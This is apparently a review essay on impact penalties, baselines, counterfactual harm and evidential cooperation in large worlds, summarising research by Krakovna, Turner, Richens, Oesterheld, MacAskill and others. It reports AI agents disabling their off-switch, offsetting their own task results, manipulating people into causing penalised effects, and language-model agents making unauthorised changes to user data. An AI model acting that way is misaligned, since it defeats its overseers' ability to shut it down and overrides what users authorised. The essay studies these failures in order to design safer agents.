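Brennan and colleagues prefer an agent that ignores stakes and learns from experience. For each kind of situation, it counts how often people rewarded the task and does the task that often. The simulation copied agents that did what people rewarded and discarded the rest, and measured each method by how much slower its agents multiplied than they could have. After 20,000 rounds, the shortfall for the learning agent was about a fifteenth of the shortfall for the best fixed weights. Raising the stakes doesn't change what such an agent does, but later training that rewards only finished tasks can gradually change it.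 In a kind of situation it has never met, the agent falls back on whatever tendency it started with.

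## From 2017: Impact measures and the choice of baseline

Weighing a task against a rule protects only the things the rule mentions. A robot carrying a box across a room may knock over a vase in its path because its designers never mentioned vases. Nobody can list everything a robot should leave alone, so some researchers have tried to penalise large effects in general. An impact measure quantifies how much an agent has changed its surroundings, and the designer subtracts it from the reward for the task.

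In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) write this as

total reward = task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

The baseline state is the state the world would be in under some other course of events, d is the distance between the two states, and β is the weight of the penalty. With a suitable β, the robot walks around the vase, because the detour adds only a few seconds. It still breaks eggs when its task is to make an omelette, because it can't get the reward any other way. A ban on all irreversible acts would also prevent it from making the omelette.

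Unlike the choice of default act in a difference reward, the choice of baseline can change which act is best for the agent, because the penalty grows as the agent moves away from the baseline.

### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the world as it was when the agent started. This works well if only the agent changes the world. Krakovna and colleagues built a grid world in which a conveyor belt carries sushi towards a customer in a restaurant. The robot only has to reach a certain square. But once the customer eats the sushi, the world can't return to its starting state, so a robot with this baseline has a reason to take the sushi off the belt.

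Another baseline is what the world would be like by now if the agent had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the robot incurs no penalty for it. In a second grid world, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the robot receives a reward for lifting it off. The vase is broken in the baseline, so the robot incurs a penalty for as long as the real vase is intact. It therefore collects its reward and puts the vase back on the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting.

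*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) avoids offsetting by using a stepwise baseline, which compares each act with doing nothing at that step only. The robot is penalized once for lifting the vase, at the moment it earns the reward. After that, doing nothing leaves the vase safe, so the robot has no reason to put it back.

This baseline misses delayed harm. If the robot puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and when it does break, it would have broken even if the robot had stood still at that step. Both teams therefore simulate and compare two futures, one in which the agent acts now and then does nothing, and one in which it does nothing from now on.

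This penalizes the agent for the delayed harm but gives it no reason to prevent that harm. Suppose a driverless car accelerates towards a red light where a pedestrian is crossing. The car receives the penalty for the predicted collision when it accelerates, whether or not it later brakes. Once it is moving, doing nothing leads to the collision, so hitting the pedestrian carries no further penalty, and braking may carry one. If the baseline is instead a world in which the car never moved, the pedestrian is alive in that world, so hitting them is penalized and the car has a reason to stop.

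So undoing one's own effects is bad in the vase case, because saving the vase was the task, and good in the pedestrian case, because the collision is only a by-product. A designer can sometimes avoid the problem by changing the reward. If the robot is rewarded for every moment the vase is safe, rather than for lifting it, the robot no longer gains by putting it back, and the never-acted baseline becomes usable again.

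### What to measure

The obvious measure of distance is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. But this reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so a robot that has broken one vase might as well break a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues look instead at everything the agent could still reach. Let R(x, y) be 1 if the agent is already in state y when it is in x, less than 1 if getting there takes time, and 0 if it can't get there at all. Then

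relative reachability penalty = average over all states y of max(R(baseline, y) − R(current, y), 0)

Each broken vase puts more states out of reach, so the penalty keeps rising.

Turner and colleagues replaced states with goals, in a method they call attainable utility preservation. Let Qᵢ(a) be how well the agent could do by goal i if it did a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Then

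penalty of a = sum over i of |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(doing nothing)|

total reward = task reward − λ × penalty of a / sum over i of Qᵢ(doing nothing)

Each term in the penalty is the difference between two acts for a single value, much as in the stakes formula. These values can be random goals. Turner and colleagues reason that spilling paint or breaking equipment interferes with many goals at once, so an agent that stays able to pursue random goals will probably also stay able to pursue the goal its designers should have given it.

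The penalty counts gains in what the agent can achieve as well as losses. Suppose that people will switch the agent off unless it disables its off-switch. Disabling the switch lets the agent achieve far more than doing nothing would, so a penalty that counted only losses would not discourage it.

### Grid worlds and SafeLife

Turner and colleagues tested variants of the penalty in five grid worlds, each with a different mistake to avoid. The table shows which agents avoided each mistake.

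| Agent | Wedging a crate in a corner | Bumping into a person | Disabling the off-switch | Putting the vase back | Blocking a pallet on its way to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Attainable utility, stepwise baseline | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Same, starting-state baseline | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Same, never-acted baseline | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
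| Same, stepwise baseline, losses only | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Relative reachability, never-acted baseline | yes | yes | no | no | yes |

The agents normally had 30 random goals, but five were enough. Krakovna and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested relative reachability with each of the three baselines. On a scale from 0 (undesired behaviour) to 1 (desired behaviour), relative reachability scored 0 in the sushi world with the starting-state baseline. A version that also penalised reversible changes scored 0 in the vase world with the never-acted baseline. With the stepwise baseline, relative reachability did well in both worlds. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi world and 0.98 in the vase world, so the penalty caused the bad behaviour.

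The researchers built each world to expose a fault they already knew about. Passing shows that a design avoids that fault, which Krakovna and colleagues call a bare minimum.

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) offered a harder test, a video game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die depending on how many live neighbours they have. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) trained agents to build or remove certain patterns in this game. They measured side effects by how far the green cells, which were unrelated to the task, ended up from where they would have been without the agent, so the score itself uses a never-acted baseline. The penalty used a single extra goal, which a neural network produced from random exploration.

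| Task | Side effects, compared with an agent without the penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build grey cells | 28% | higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |
| Build grey cells among more green ones | 63% | lower |
| Build grey cells while yellow ones appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

They also tried a penalty for any difference from the starting state. It worked well against side effects in the three tasks where little changed on its own. When yellow cells kept appearing, the agent wandered and usually earned nothing, which is the sushi problem on a larger scale.

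These results come from the levels the agents had trained on. When the penalty was too heavy, the agent stopped moving. *RLVP* (2026) calls this the inaction trap and reports that when an agent learned only from the penalty, its task success fell to zero in every run.

Later work still compares actions with doing nothing but changes what goes into the comparison. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline in an agent that also models other people. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) replace the extra goals with scores from several overseers in order to restrain agents built on language models.

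### Whose effects count

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Alexander Turner described a dilemma for any measure of effects on the world, and he restates it in *Towards a New Impact Measure*. If an agent is penalized for everyone's effects, it has a reason to stop other people from acting, which Turner calls clinginess. If it isn't penalized for what other people do, it has a reason to get them to cause the effects it would be penalized for causing itself.

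Both problems can arise in the village. At dawn everyone is at home, so nobody is watching the river. Suppose Ann is penalized for any change from this state, whoever causes it. If she stays at home, Ben sees that nobody is at the river and goes to watch it, which raises Watch from 0 to 30. She could avoid the penalty for this change by locking him in. Now suppose she is not penalized for Ben's acts. If she wants someone at the river but would be penalized for going herself, she can stay at home and let him go. That is harmless enough, but she would also avoid a penalty if she sent him there at gunpoint.

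Turner first tried to separate the two people's effects by comparing the agent's plan with doing nothing, while the other person acts in both cases as if the agent had carried out the plan. This lets people change their minds without the agent being penalized for it. In the village, it means holding Ben's action fixed at what he would do if Ann carried out her plan. Ann's null act, the one that counts as doing nothing, is staying at home. The table shows how going to the river changes each value.

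| Ben | Bridge | Watch | Promise | Total size of the changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen at home | 0 | +30 | −10 | 40 |
| Responding to Ann | 0 | 0 | −10 | 10 |

Suppose Ann received a reward of 25 for going to the river and a penalty of 1 for each point of change. She would stay at home if the calculation held Ben's actions fixed and go if it simulated his response. If only losses were penalized, her penalty would be 10 in both cases. Whether good changes count can therefore matter as much as how the calculation treats other people.

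Holding the other person's actions fixed also gives the wrong result when those actions depend on the agent's. Suppose a robot pushes a vase to the left and a person then decides to smash it. If the robot had done nothing, the same movements by the person would have missed the vase, so the measure penalizes the robot for the person's decision. Turner then compared the two courses of events step by step and let the person react to each. This removed the penalty for the smashed vase, but the robot also received no penalty if it had talked the person into smashing it. He doubted that any method could tell manipulation from ordinary influence without a judgement about which kinds of influence are acceptable.

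His solution was to measure changes in what the agent itself could achieve, instead of effects on the world, which led to attainable utility preservation. Other people's acts then matter only if they affect what the agent can achieve. But *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that this protects the agent's options rather than anyone else's. A vase on the far side of the world could break without changing what a robot here can do. Some defenders accept this because they mainly want to stop a capable agent from gaining power, and the agent's own options are the right thing to measure for that purpose.

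### Giving other people weight

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, count the effects on other people directly. In one of their experiments, two agents each have to make a box, and both need the only key to the factory. The first agent learns by trial and error to maximise

its own reward + α × the second agent's reward

The second agent collects the materials and the key, and if the key is gone, it waits for the first agent to bring it back. Its actions depend on what the first agent does, but its policy is fixed, like Ben's when he can see Ann.

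| Weight α on the second agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

At the lowest weights, the first agent leaves with the key and the second never makes its box. Returning the key leaves the first agent 1 worse off and the second 90 better off, so it becomes worthwhile once α is above 1/90, or about 0.011. When α is above 1, the first agent lets the second have the key first, which leaves the first 8 worse off and the second 8 better off. This doesn't change the total, so the whole improvement in the total comes from returning the key, which takes only a very small weight on the second agent.

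A person is less predictable than this second agent. Someone who learned that the robot always returned the key might stop hurrying to get it first, and a fixed policy leaves out this change. The designer also has to know roughly what other people want and put their rewards on a common scale, as one would when comparing rival moral theories.

Considerate agents can be clingy too. In another of the paper's examples, three agents are heading for an exit, and the shortest way runs through the second agent's garden. The second agent loses 20 whenever someone walks through it. If the first agent gives the second a weight of 1, it takes the longer path. If the weight is 10, the first agent also spends 50 on a fence, which forces the third agent to go round as well.

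This method rewards help as well as penalising harm, so it doesn't need a baseline. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also describe a version with a baseline, which gives no credit for making others better off than they were at the start. In this version, an agent that could move a doll closer to most of the others leaves it where it is, because moving it would make one of the others worse off.

### An empty road or a driver who lets go

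Krakovna and colleagues noticed that doing nothing can be disastrous. For a car on a winding road, doing nothing at any given moment leads to a crash. Spilling coffee on the seats adds little to the damage from a crash, so a stepwise penalty gives the car no reason to avoid it. Following the road would be a better baseline, but a baseline like that is hard to define for every task.

In an online discussion, one researcher applied the stepwise baseline to human drivers. If doing nothing means letting go of the wheel, then other drivers have a huge effect on you all the time by staying conscious and not causing a pile-up. Another researcher replied that the natural comparison was with a driver who had never left the garage. The first answered that the road would then always be empty, so other drivers would still constantly affect you by preventing you from driving at 120 miles an hour. It is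 also unclear when a person's inaction should begin, whereas a robot's training run has a definite start.

But the road is empty only if every driver stays at home. If one driver stays at home and the rest drive as usual, the road is about as busy as before, and that driver has hardly any effect on you. So part of the dispute is about the rule for the others rather than the baseline.

The first researcher preferred to compare people's actions with what the affected person expected. By this measure, ordinary driving has almost no impact, while a driver passing out at the wheel has a large one. The second objected that this is also a counterfactual, and that it needs a lot of information from people, who may be unsure what they expected. The first agreed that it would be hard to code, and offered it as an account of what people call impact rather than as a penalty for machines.

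### Harm and the golf clubs

Expectations also affect judgements about harm. Philosophers commonly hold that an act harms someone if she would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this into a formula that compares the act with a default act. If act a led to outcome y, and U is how well off the person is, then

harm of a = sum over outcomes z of P(the default would have led to z, given that a led to y) × max(0, U(z) − U(y))

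They illustrate it with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The default is no treatment. One treatment cures 60 percent of patients and does nothing for the rest, while another cures 80 percent and kills the other 20 percent.

| Treatment | Patients who survive | Saved by the treatment | Killed by it who would have lived |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 30% | 0% |
| Second | 80% | 40% | 10% |

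An agent that maximises survival is indifferent between the two treatments, but one that gives any extra weight to avoiding harm will choose the first. The survival figures alone don't show this difference in harm. Working out who would have lived without a treatment requires a model of how it acts on each patient.

Richens and colleagues also used a published model of how patients respond to the drug aripiprazole. In the model, lowering the dose slightly from the one with the greatest average benefit reduced that benefit by 2 percent and the expected harm by 90 percent. The harm figure depends on the model's assumptions about how each treated patient would have done without the drug, which no trial can observe.

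The default can decide whether there was any harm. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) discusses an example in which Batman thinks of giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, yet it seems wrong to say that Batman harmed him. Saying so seems much more reasonable if Robin has been Batman's caddy for years and has received new clubs every season. Similarly, a customer who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States but perhaps not in Europe.

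Ann's choice affects Ben in the same way. He gets 30 if she watches the river and 25 if she stays at home and he has to go himself. Staying at home therefore harms him by 5 if the default is that she watches, but does him no harm if the default is that she stays at home. She has a habit of doing one and has promised to do the other, so the default depends on whether we go by her habit or her promise.

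Harm also depends on whether other people's actions are frozen or they can respond. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, and Eve would have stolen them a moment later if Alice hadn't. If Eve is frozen, Bob would have kept his clubs, so Alice harmed him. If Eve can respond, he would have lost them anyway, so the harm is zero. This matches what happens to Watch when Ben is frozen or allowed to respond.

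Richens and colleagues freeze Eve in this case, but not in every case. They compare two others. In one, Alice steals one dollar from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing two. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who is too far away to rescue him, shoots him so that he dies without pain. The two cases have the same causal structure and the same ranking of outcomes. Alice does harm in both if Eve is frozen and in neither if Eve responds. Richens and colleagues freeze Eve in the theft case but let her respond in the shooting case, because Alice fires only to prevent the torture.

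Beckers and colleagues object that this freedom lets people tailor the result. They also object to using a default act. If a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a rare and terrible reaction, the act counts as harmless under the formula because it was the default. Beckers and colleagues prefer a default level of wellbeing, and count an act as harmful if it causes an outcome below that level when some alternative could have led to a better one. Richens and colleagues answer that anyone asking whether the drug harmed the patient should compare it with no drug. They say the guidelines are the right default for asking whether the doctor failed in a duty.

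This reply works for the doctor, but the objection about tailoring remains. The theft and the shooting have the same structure, so no formula based only on structure and outcomes can distinguish them, and the choice of rule has to come from a moral judgement about the case. A default level of wellbeing doesn't remove the need for judgement either, since Beckers and colleagues leave the right level open to debate.

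### Is any baseline natural?

The researcher who raised the driving example suspected that no natural baseline exists, because every baseline is a counterfactual. Even a world in which an AI system never acted is hard to describe. If the system did nothing after its designers switched it on, they would probably decide it didn't work and build a different one, and the baseline would have to include whatever that one did.

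One reply is that a baseline only has to filter out changes the agent didn't cause. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes it as a reference point for measuring impact rather than a standard of performance, so it needn't be a good or expected outcome. This is a fair defence of the never-acted baseline in the sushi restaurant, but it is less convincing for the car on the winding road, where filtering out the effects of a crash also filters out the spilt coffee.

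Richens and colleagues see no need for a natural baseline. Nobody can say how effective a drug is without comparing it with something, and medical researchers choose the comparison to suit the question. Their view seems right, but it gives up some of the original hope that a general penalty would spare designers from deciding case by case what a machine should leave alone.

Recent tests of AI agents on office work do assess side effects case by case. They check for what *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) calls harmful success, such as when an agent completes an innocent request but also deletes unrelated files. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), every task has a list of changes the user has authorised, and any other change counts as a side effect, whatever would have happened if the agent had done nothing. For example, if a user asks for a reply to a customer's email about an outage and the agent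 also comments on an internal ticket about it, the comment is a side effect.

Eleven language models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer models have since replaced, each attempted 201 such tasks. They made unauthorised changes in 15.2 percent of runs, from 5.5 percent for the most careful model to 25.9 percent for the least. Much of this came from ambiguous requests, such as one to forward an email when two emails fitted the description. The models had instructions to ask in such cases, but went ahead without asking 38.8 percent of the time. When the request was clear, 4.1 percent of successful runs included an unauthorised change. These figures don't measure damage, so an unauthorised but harmless comment counts as much as cancelling a whole series of meetings.

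## From 2017: Stakes when distant agents choose as you do

Impact measures count only what an agent's act causes. On the evidential view, an act can also matter to places it can never affect, because it is evidence of what similar agents do there. With two like-minded neighbours, the evidential stakes of the bridge were already ten times the causal stakes. A large enough universe could contain billions of like-minded agents.

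### A letter to twenty people

*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) starts with a game adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who think alike about odd problems receive the same letter and cannot talk to one another. Each replies with C or D. Replying C adds 2 dollars to each of the other 19 people's accounts, and replying D adds 5 dollars to the sender's own. Nobody cares about anyone else's account.

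D pays its sender 5 dollars more than C does, whatever the others do. If all 20 send D, they get 5 dollars each, but if all 20 send C, they get 38 dollars each. Suppose sending C raises the probability that each of the others sends C by c. The evidential gain from C is then 19 × 2 × c, or 38c dollars, which is more than the 5 dollars given up when c is above about 0.13.

Oesterheld moves this game to a universe so large that it holds many agents who reason alike but want different things. One agent cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering is left. She can add 1 point to her own value, or 100 points to the values of distant agents who also care about art and science. Elsewhere, an art lover lives in a world full of interesting things and misery, and she could relieve the misery with little sacrifice. The two can never reach each other, but if they reason in the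 same way, one's choice to help is evidence that the other helps too. This idea is now usually called evidential cooperation in large worlds, or ECL.

The person you help doesn't have to be able to help you. Suppose n agents always choose alike, and each can either add x points to her own value or add y points to the value of each of k others picked at random. If everyone helps, n × k additions of y points are spread over n agents, so each agent can expect her value to gain k × y points. Helping is better when k × y is more than x, so an agent's own value gets no priority.

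The correlations don't have to be strong either. If your helping is evidence that each of a billion distant agents is 1 percentage point more likely to help, the expected number of helpers rises by 10 million.

### Which values gain

How much a value gains depends on what it counts. Suppose a thousand distant villages each have an Ann whose neighbours stay at home whatever she does. If our Ann goes to the river, each of the others is 1 percentage point more likely to go to hers than if our Ann had gone elsewhere. The same holds for staying at home.

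| Value | What it counts | Causal stakes | Evidential stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | this river only | 30 | 30 |
| Watch | every village's river | 30 | 330 |
| Promise | this Ann's promise only | 10 | 10 |
| Promise | every Ann's promise | 10 | 110 |

If Watch alone extends to the other villages, its stakes rise from 3 times those of Promise to 33 times. If Promise alone does, its stakes become higher than those of Watch.

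Oesterheld lists five conditions that must hold for agents with different aims to gain by helping one another. An agent must care about the state of the world, not only about her own acts or feelings, and she must care about distant places. Others must be able to work out what she values and have the power to advance it. Everyone must also end up better off if everyone helps. If Ann wants to keep her own word but doesn't mind whether other people keep theirs, she fails the first condition and has nothing to gain from strangers.

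Values that meet these conditions can still differ a great deal in how much help they attract. *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, a 2018 post by Lukas Gloor on the blog of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, argues that a value attracts more help if many agents who reason this way hold it, if outsiders understand it, and if it is easy to advance. Simple values, such as utilitarian ones, are probably easy for outsiders to understand, and parochial ones hard. Gloor would scale each value by its variance, which gives extra weight to values that are hard to advance, so that agents take the rare chances to do a lot for them.

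He also warns of a mistake he calls superrationalizing. Suppose your favourite cause is popular, and you decide that everyone should simply work on popular causes. You are counting on people with unpopular causes to reason as you did, but you chose this simple rule because it suited you, and they don't share that reason. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) treats the choice of a fair compromise as a bargaining problem in which agents are unsure about one another's values and circumstances.

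Gloor pointed out that having more kinds of agent take part need not raise the stakes for each, because every new kind also needs a share of the attention, which offsets the wider reach. Oesterheld replied that this offset doesn't apply to additional agents with your own values. If 10 of them choose as you do under one theory and a million do under another, far more is at stake for your values if the second theory is true.

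### The Evidentialist's Wager

This assumes that evidential expectation is the right guide. MacAskill and colleagues argue that an altruist should usually follow it even if she thinks it is probably the wrong guide. Their main example, Moral Newcomb, replaces the money in Newcomb's problem with medicine. The visible box holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease, and the opaque box holds ten doses or none.

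| | Ten doses in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box alone | 10 lives | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 11 lives | 1 life |

If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, the evidential expectation is 9.9 lives for taking one box and 1.1 for taking both, so taking one box is better by 8.8 lives. Causally, taking both is better by 1 life.

The argument begins with hedging, which means giving some weight to a theory one doubts when much more is at stake according to that theory. MacAskill and colleagues support hedging with pairs of cases. Suppose the visible box holds $980,000 and the opaque box may hold a million. With the same predictor, the two choices are evidentially equal, and taking both boxes is causally better by $980,000. If the visible box is empty instead, the choices are causally equal, and taking only the opaque box is evidentially better by $980,000.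 It seems clear that one should take both boxes in the first case and only the opaque box in the second. Neither theory alone requires both answers, but anyone who gives some weight to each theory will reach them.

In another pair of cases, evidential theory favours taking only the opaque box each time, and causal theory favours taking both boxes. In the first case, the opaque box may hold a million doses and the visible box holds a stick of gum, and most people would feel foolish taking the gum. In the second, the visible box holds a million doses and the opaque box may hold another million plus the gum, and taking both seems right. People who switch between the cases seem to be responding to the stakes.

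MacAskill and colleagues mention an experiment they ran with others, in which people were more likely to take one box when the evidential stakes were higher than the causal ones. They give it a single sentence, with no figures or description of the design, so it is hard to say how strong the effect was. The experiment shows that people hedge, but not whether they ought to.

In a further argument, an agent can pay 5 dollars for a book from the year 10,000 that proves which decision theory is correct. Not buying it before a choice like Moral Newcomb would seem reckless. But each theory, if true, implies that she should keep her 5 dollars and do what the theory recommends. She has a reason to pay only if she takes her own uncertainty into account.

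MacAskill and colleagues then put causal and evidential decision theory on a common scale by giving them the same value function. They do so because, unlike rival moral theories, the two disagree only about which probabilities to use. A life saved therefore counts the same in both, and the stakes in Moral Newcomb are 8.8 against 1.

That isn't enough for someone with 1 percent credence in evidential theory. Weighted by credence, taking one box gains 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 and loses 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, so the evidential stakes would have to be 11.25 times as large for taking one box to break even.

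Finally, suppose many agents elsewhere face the same problem, and if you take one box, each of them is 1 percentage point more likely to do the same. Each agent then adds 0.088 lives to the evidential stakes and nothing to the causal stakes.

| Correlated agents | Evidential stakes | Weighted by 1% | Causal stakes weighted by 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.8 | 0.088 | 0.99 |
| 1,025 | 99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
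| 1,000,000 | 88,009 | 880 | 0.99 |

MacAskill and colleagues cite an estimate that Earth alone could support 10¹⁶ future lives. If one in a million of those people faced such a problem, the agent would break even with an average shift of about one in a billion.

The wager works only for someone who cares about the lives those people save. It applies equally to functional decision theory and to any other theory that, unlike causal decision theory, counts correlated choices.

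### Is the scale fair?

One objection is that the common scale is biased towards evidential theory. Scaling total and average utilitarianism to agree about one-person worlds favours the total theory, and making causal and evidential theory agree when nobody else is correlated with the agent could introduce the same kind of bias.

MacAskill and colleagues reply with a case called Evil Twin. The visible box holds $10,000 for a good charity, and the opaque box may hold $20,000. The agent's evil twin faces the same choice with half the money and always chooses as she does. He gives his winnings to an anti-charity that undoes the good charity's work dollar for dollar.

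| | Causal stakes | Evidential stakes |
|---|---|---|
| No twin | $10,000 | $9,600 |
| One evil twin | $10,000 | $4,800 |

Here the correlation lowers the evidential stakes, so the scale doesn't favour evidential theory in every case. The causal stakes were slightly higher even without the twin. With two evil twins, the evidential stakes fall to zero. With five, they rise to 14,400 dollars but now favour taking both boxes, since the twins would do more harm than the agent would do good.

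The reply seems right, because the lopsided result in Moral Newcomb comes from a claim about how many similar agents exist. Someone who rejects that claim can keep the scale and avoid the conclusion.

### Uncertainty all the way up

A harder objection is that an agent unsure between two decision theories should also be unsure how to handle that uncertainty. She could hedge between the theories or follow the one she finds most credible. To choose between these approaches, she needs a higher-level theory, which she should also doubt, and so on without end. MacAskill and colleagues call this a major challenge and assume that it has some solution. They therefore conclude only that if people ought to hedge, altruists should generally do what evidential theory recommends.

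If infinitely many copies of the agent face Moral Newcomb, ordinary arithmetic gives an infinite number of lives saved whether they all take one box or all take both, so the totals don't rank the acts. MacAskill and colleagues instead compare the acts within larger and larger regions around the agent, and count one as better if it has the higher expected value in every region beyond a certain size. As the regions grow, the evidential stakes increase without limit while the causal stakes stay at one life, so any credence in evidential theory above zero is enough to favor taking one box.

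But the rule depends on where people live. Some distant agents may tend to do the opposite of what the agent does. If we rearrange the same people so that those whom such agents save are always nearer, the rule favours taking both boxes, although nobody's life has gone better or worse. MacAskill and colleagues answer that theories which ignore location cannot compare many infinite worlds. That is a real drawback, but so is a rule under which the slightest doubt about causal theory settles the matter. A moral theory with tiny credence and enormous stakes creates the same problem.

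### Agents who share your values and agents who don't

Moral Newcomb requires only agents who save lives, but helping other people's values in the hope of a return also requires agents with different values whose choices correlate with yours. In *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, Chi Nguyen and Will Aldred show how much this correlation matters, using a model of a million agents, 10,000 of whom share your values. Each agent can put $1 towards her own values or split $3 evenly among everyone's. Your choice makes each agent with your values 0.2 percentage points more likely to choose the same way, and each of the others 0.1 points more likely.

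Keeping the dollar brings your values about 21 dollars, nearly all of it from agents like you who also keep theirs. Sharing brings about 30 dollars, nearly all of it from agents with other values. If your influence on agents with other values were 0.02 points instead of 0.1, sharing would bring only 6.6 dollars. Sharing breaks even with keeping when your influence on them is roughly a third of your influence on agents who share your values. When the population is large, the overall strength of the correlations hardly matters. Nguyen and Aldred describe the size of the ratio between the two influences as highly contested, and Nguyen thinks it is large enough to favor sharing.

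Martín Soto's *Comparing alignment to other AGI interventions* (2024) applies the same distinction to work on advanced AI. Alignment work makes it more likely that our AI will have our values. Other work could make the AI more cooperative if it does have them, or more cooperative if it doesn't. The model divides all powerful agents, perhaps from many planets, by whether they have our values and whether they are cooperative. If b is how well bargaining between them goes for our values, then

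total value = b × (value if bargaining goes as well as possible) + (1 − b) × (value if it goes as badly as possible)

To compare the three kinds of work, the model uses partial derivatives, which measure how fast one quantity changes with another while the rest stay fixed. Let a be the effort spent on alignment, p the probability that our AI has our values, F the share of all agents that have them, and m our own AI's share. Leaving aside side effects on how many agents are cooperative,

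gain from a little more alignment work = (dU/dF) × m × (dp/da)

where U is total value. The basic model changes only our own AI and leaves every other agent as it was, so this is the rule that holds others fixed. It also assumes that each extra hour of work achieves as much as the last, and that cooperativeness matters only through bargaining.

The extended model also accounts for correlation between our choices and those of other civilisations. It has one number for how much our choice of work raises the chance that a civilisation with our values makes the same choice, and another for civilisations with different values. Our values gain nothing if a civilisation with different values aligns its AI, but may gain a good deal if it makes its AI more cooperative. Correlation with such civilisations therefore favours work on cooperation, while correlation with civilisations that share our values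 can raise the stakes of all three.

The model also allows for negative evidence. Effort spent on one kind of work can't go to the others, so each unit of evidence that other civilisations do one kind counts as half a unit against each of the other two. The correlations are guesses, but Soto found that small ones often decided which work came out best, though they didn't outweigh everything else.

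### Why similar agents may want the same things

In *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* (2023), Jim Buhler accepts the argument in theory but doubts that it should change what anyone does. He argues that for two people's choices to correlate, they must accept the same decision theory, form beliefs in similar ways, and have seen similar evidence. When two agents are that alike, the most likely explanation is a common origin, such as shared genes or experiences, which also tends to give them common values.

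In Buhler's example, Alice before lunch is obviously more likely to choose as Alice does after lunch than a random distant stranger who accepts the same decision theory. Alice wants the same things before and after lunch, but she may still choose differently if her mood changes or someone else explains the problem to her. The few strangers who do match her could value almost anything, so she will probably lose out if she spends her effort on a guess about their values.

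In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) proposes a model of decision-making in which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. He doubts that evidential cooperation can guide humans or early AI systems, and thinks it probably can't guide advanced ones either.

Oesterheld had argued that agents with any values can use the same decision theory. Even a group of sadists, playing Hofstadter's game for hours of torture instead of dollars, would do better by their own values if they all sent C. This example shows that agents with different values can be correlated, but it doesn't show that the correlation is at least a third as strong as between agents with the same values, which the model with a million agents requires.

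If the sceptics are right about which agents resemble each other, the values we would have advanced only in the hope of a return lose stakes. The suffering reducer, for example, then has no reason to improve the art lover's world. Values that we share with many distant agents keep their high stakes. Watch still has 330 points at stake if the other Anns care about every river, and the wager in Moral Newcomb still works. But if correlations are as fragile as Buhler thinks, we may not know how large they are even among agents with the same values, and those extra stakes become doubtful too.

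We would also need to know their direction, since some agents might tend to choose the opposite of what we do. MacAskill and colleagues reply that it would be a striking coincidence if these agents exactly balanced the similar ones, and that if they were the larger group, evidential theory would recommend taking both boxes and the stakes would still be high. This doesn't help someone who has no idea which group is larger, because if she thinks each possibility equally likely, the expected effects cancel without any coincidence.

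Oesterheld's better answer is that if you learned that one randomly chosen agent had decided to help, you would expect more of the others to help. Opposition is also mathematically limited, because two agents who both do the opposite of a third must do the same as each other. Covariance measures how far two choices vary together. When n agents each choose whether to help, an average agent's covariances with all the others can add up to as much as (n − 1)/4, but never to less than −1/4.

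### If the argument works

In *Implications of ECL*, Finnveden works out what should change if the sceptics are wrong. His advice is for people who would care mostly about distant effects if they believed their choices had them. He estimates that his choices give at least 10 percent as much evidence about people with different values as about people who share his, so he should give their values at least 10 percent as much weight as his own. With a ratio of 10 percent in Nguyen and Aldred's model, sharing would have to multiply the money about tenfold to be worthwhile.

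That still leaves ways to do a lot of good with little effort. Among people who try to improve the very long-run future, some mainly want to bring about good things and others mainly want to prevent suffering. Finnveden thinks each group should take easy chances to help the other, avoid doing it serious harm, and choose work partly by who is best at it. Two factions fighting over influence should also spend less effort on the fight and more on goals they share, such as preventing disasters.

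Finnveden finds a larger effect for work on how a future AI, especially one without our values, would treat alien civilisations. Evidential cooperation might make this work 1.5 to 10 times as valuable. It makes preventing human extinction from causes other than AI slightly less important, because aliens might use some of the space we left empty. Finnveden estimates that if we went extinct, only about a third of the space we would have reached first would stay out of aliens' reach, and he guesses that there is a one in three chance that intelligence would never evolve on Earth again. Multiplying the two gives about a tenth, so even someone who cared about alien values as much as her own would divide the importance of preventing extinction by 10 at most. He expects it to fall by less than half, since he would be surprised if alien values deserved more than half the weight of ours.

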